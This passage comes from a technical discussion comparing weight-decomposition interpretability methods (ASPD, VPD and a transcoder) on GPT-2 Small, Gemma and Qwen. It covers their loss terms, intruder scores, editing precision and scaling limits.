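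The link to activation features does not fully explain ASPD's success. The transcoder, which lacks the second loss term, did slightly better than ASPD on Qwen. It also did better at targeted edits on Gemma, where its advantage over removing random components was 4.3-fold for single features, compared with 2.7-fold for ASPD.

### What ASPD gives up

ASPD has no loss that makes its components sum to the original matrix, and no ablation loss, which would test the effect of removing inactive components in different combinations. Cao and colleagues left both out after trying them on other methods. Adding a random version of the ablation loss to the transcoder cut its intruder scores to 0.18, 0.24 and 0.22, about the same as guessing. Removing the ablation loss from VPD (with ASPD's output loss added) lowered the intruder score on GPT-2 Small from 0.43 to 0.28, raised it slightly on the other two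 models, and made edits less precise on all three. The ablation loss therefore does not fully explain VPD's trouble with larger models.

The case for ASPD is that a strict standard is of little use if the method that enforces it finds nothing interpretable in a larger model. ASPD also gets a direct training signal at the matrix itself, whereas VPD has to learn from changes in predictions many layers later. Cao and colleagues accept that the ablation loss encourages independently editable components and prevents feature splitting by design, but they doubt whether such components are obtainable in practice.

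The argument for VPD's losses is that ASPD's objective permits false decompositions that VPD's masks would penalise. In the earlier example, a 2×2 identity matrix has one component for each of four lines of inputs. Both terms of ASPD's loss can be zero for this decomposition, even though the components add up to twice the original matrix. Deleting the 0° component from the weights changes the output for the input (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (0, 1), even though that component was inactive on this input.

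Real edits with ASPD suggest that such side effects are common. When Cao and colleagues removed the components most closely linked to a single feature, that feature accounted for only 4.0% of the total change in feature activations in GPT-2 Small, 1.3% in Gemma and 5.3% in Qwen. These shares are several times higher than those for random components. Some spread is unavoidable because features overlap, but these edits are still far from removing one independent part.

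ASPD's gain in scale is also limited, because Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix at a time in their two larger models, including Qwen-3-8B. The largest model they decomposed in full was GPT-2 Small, with 442,368 components across 72 matrices. An average of 32 components were active in each matrix, or about 2,300 per token. VPD used 205 per token for the 24 matrices of a smaller model. Applying VPD's search for damaging masks to ASPD's components would show how much the model's predictions depend on the components that ASPD leaves inactive.
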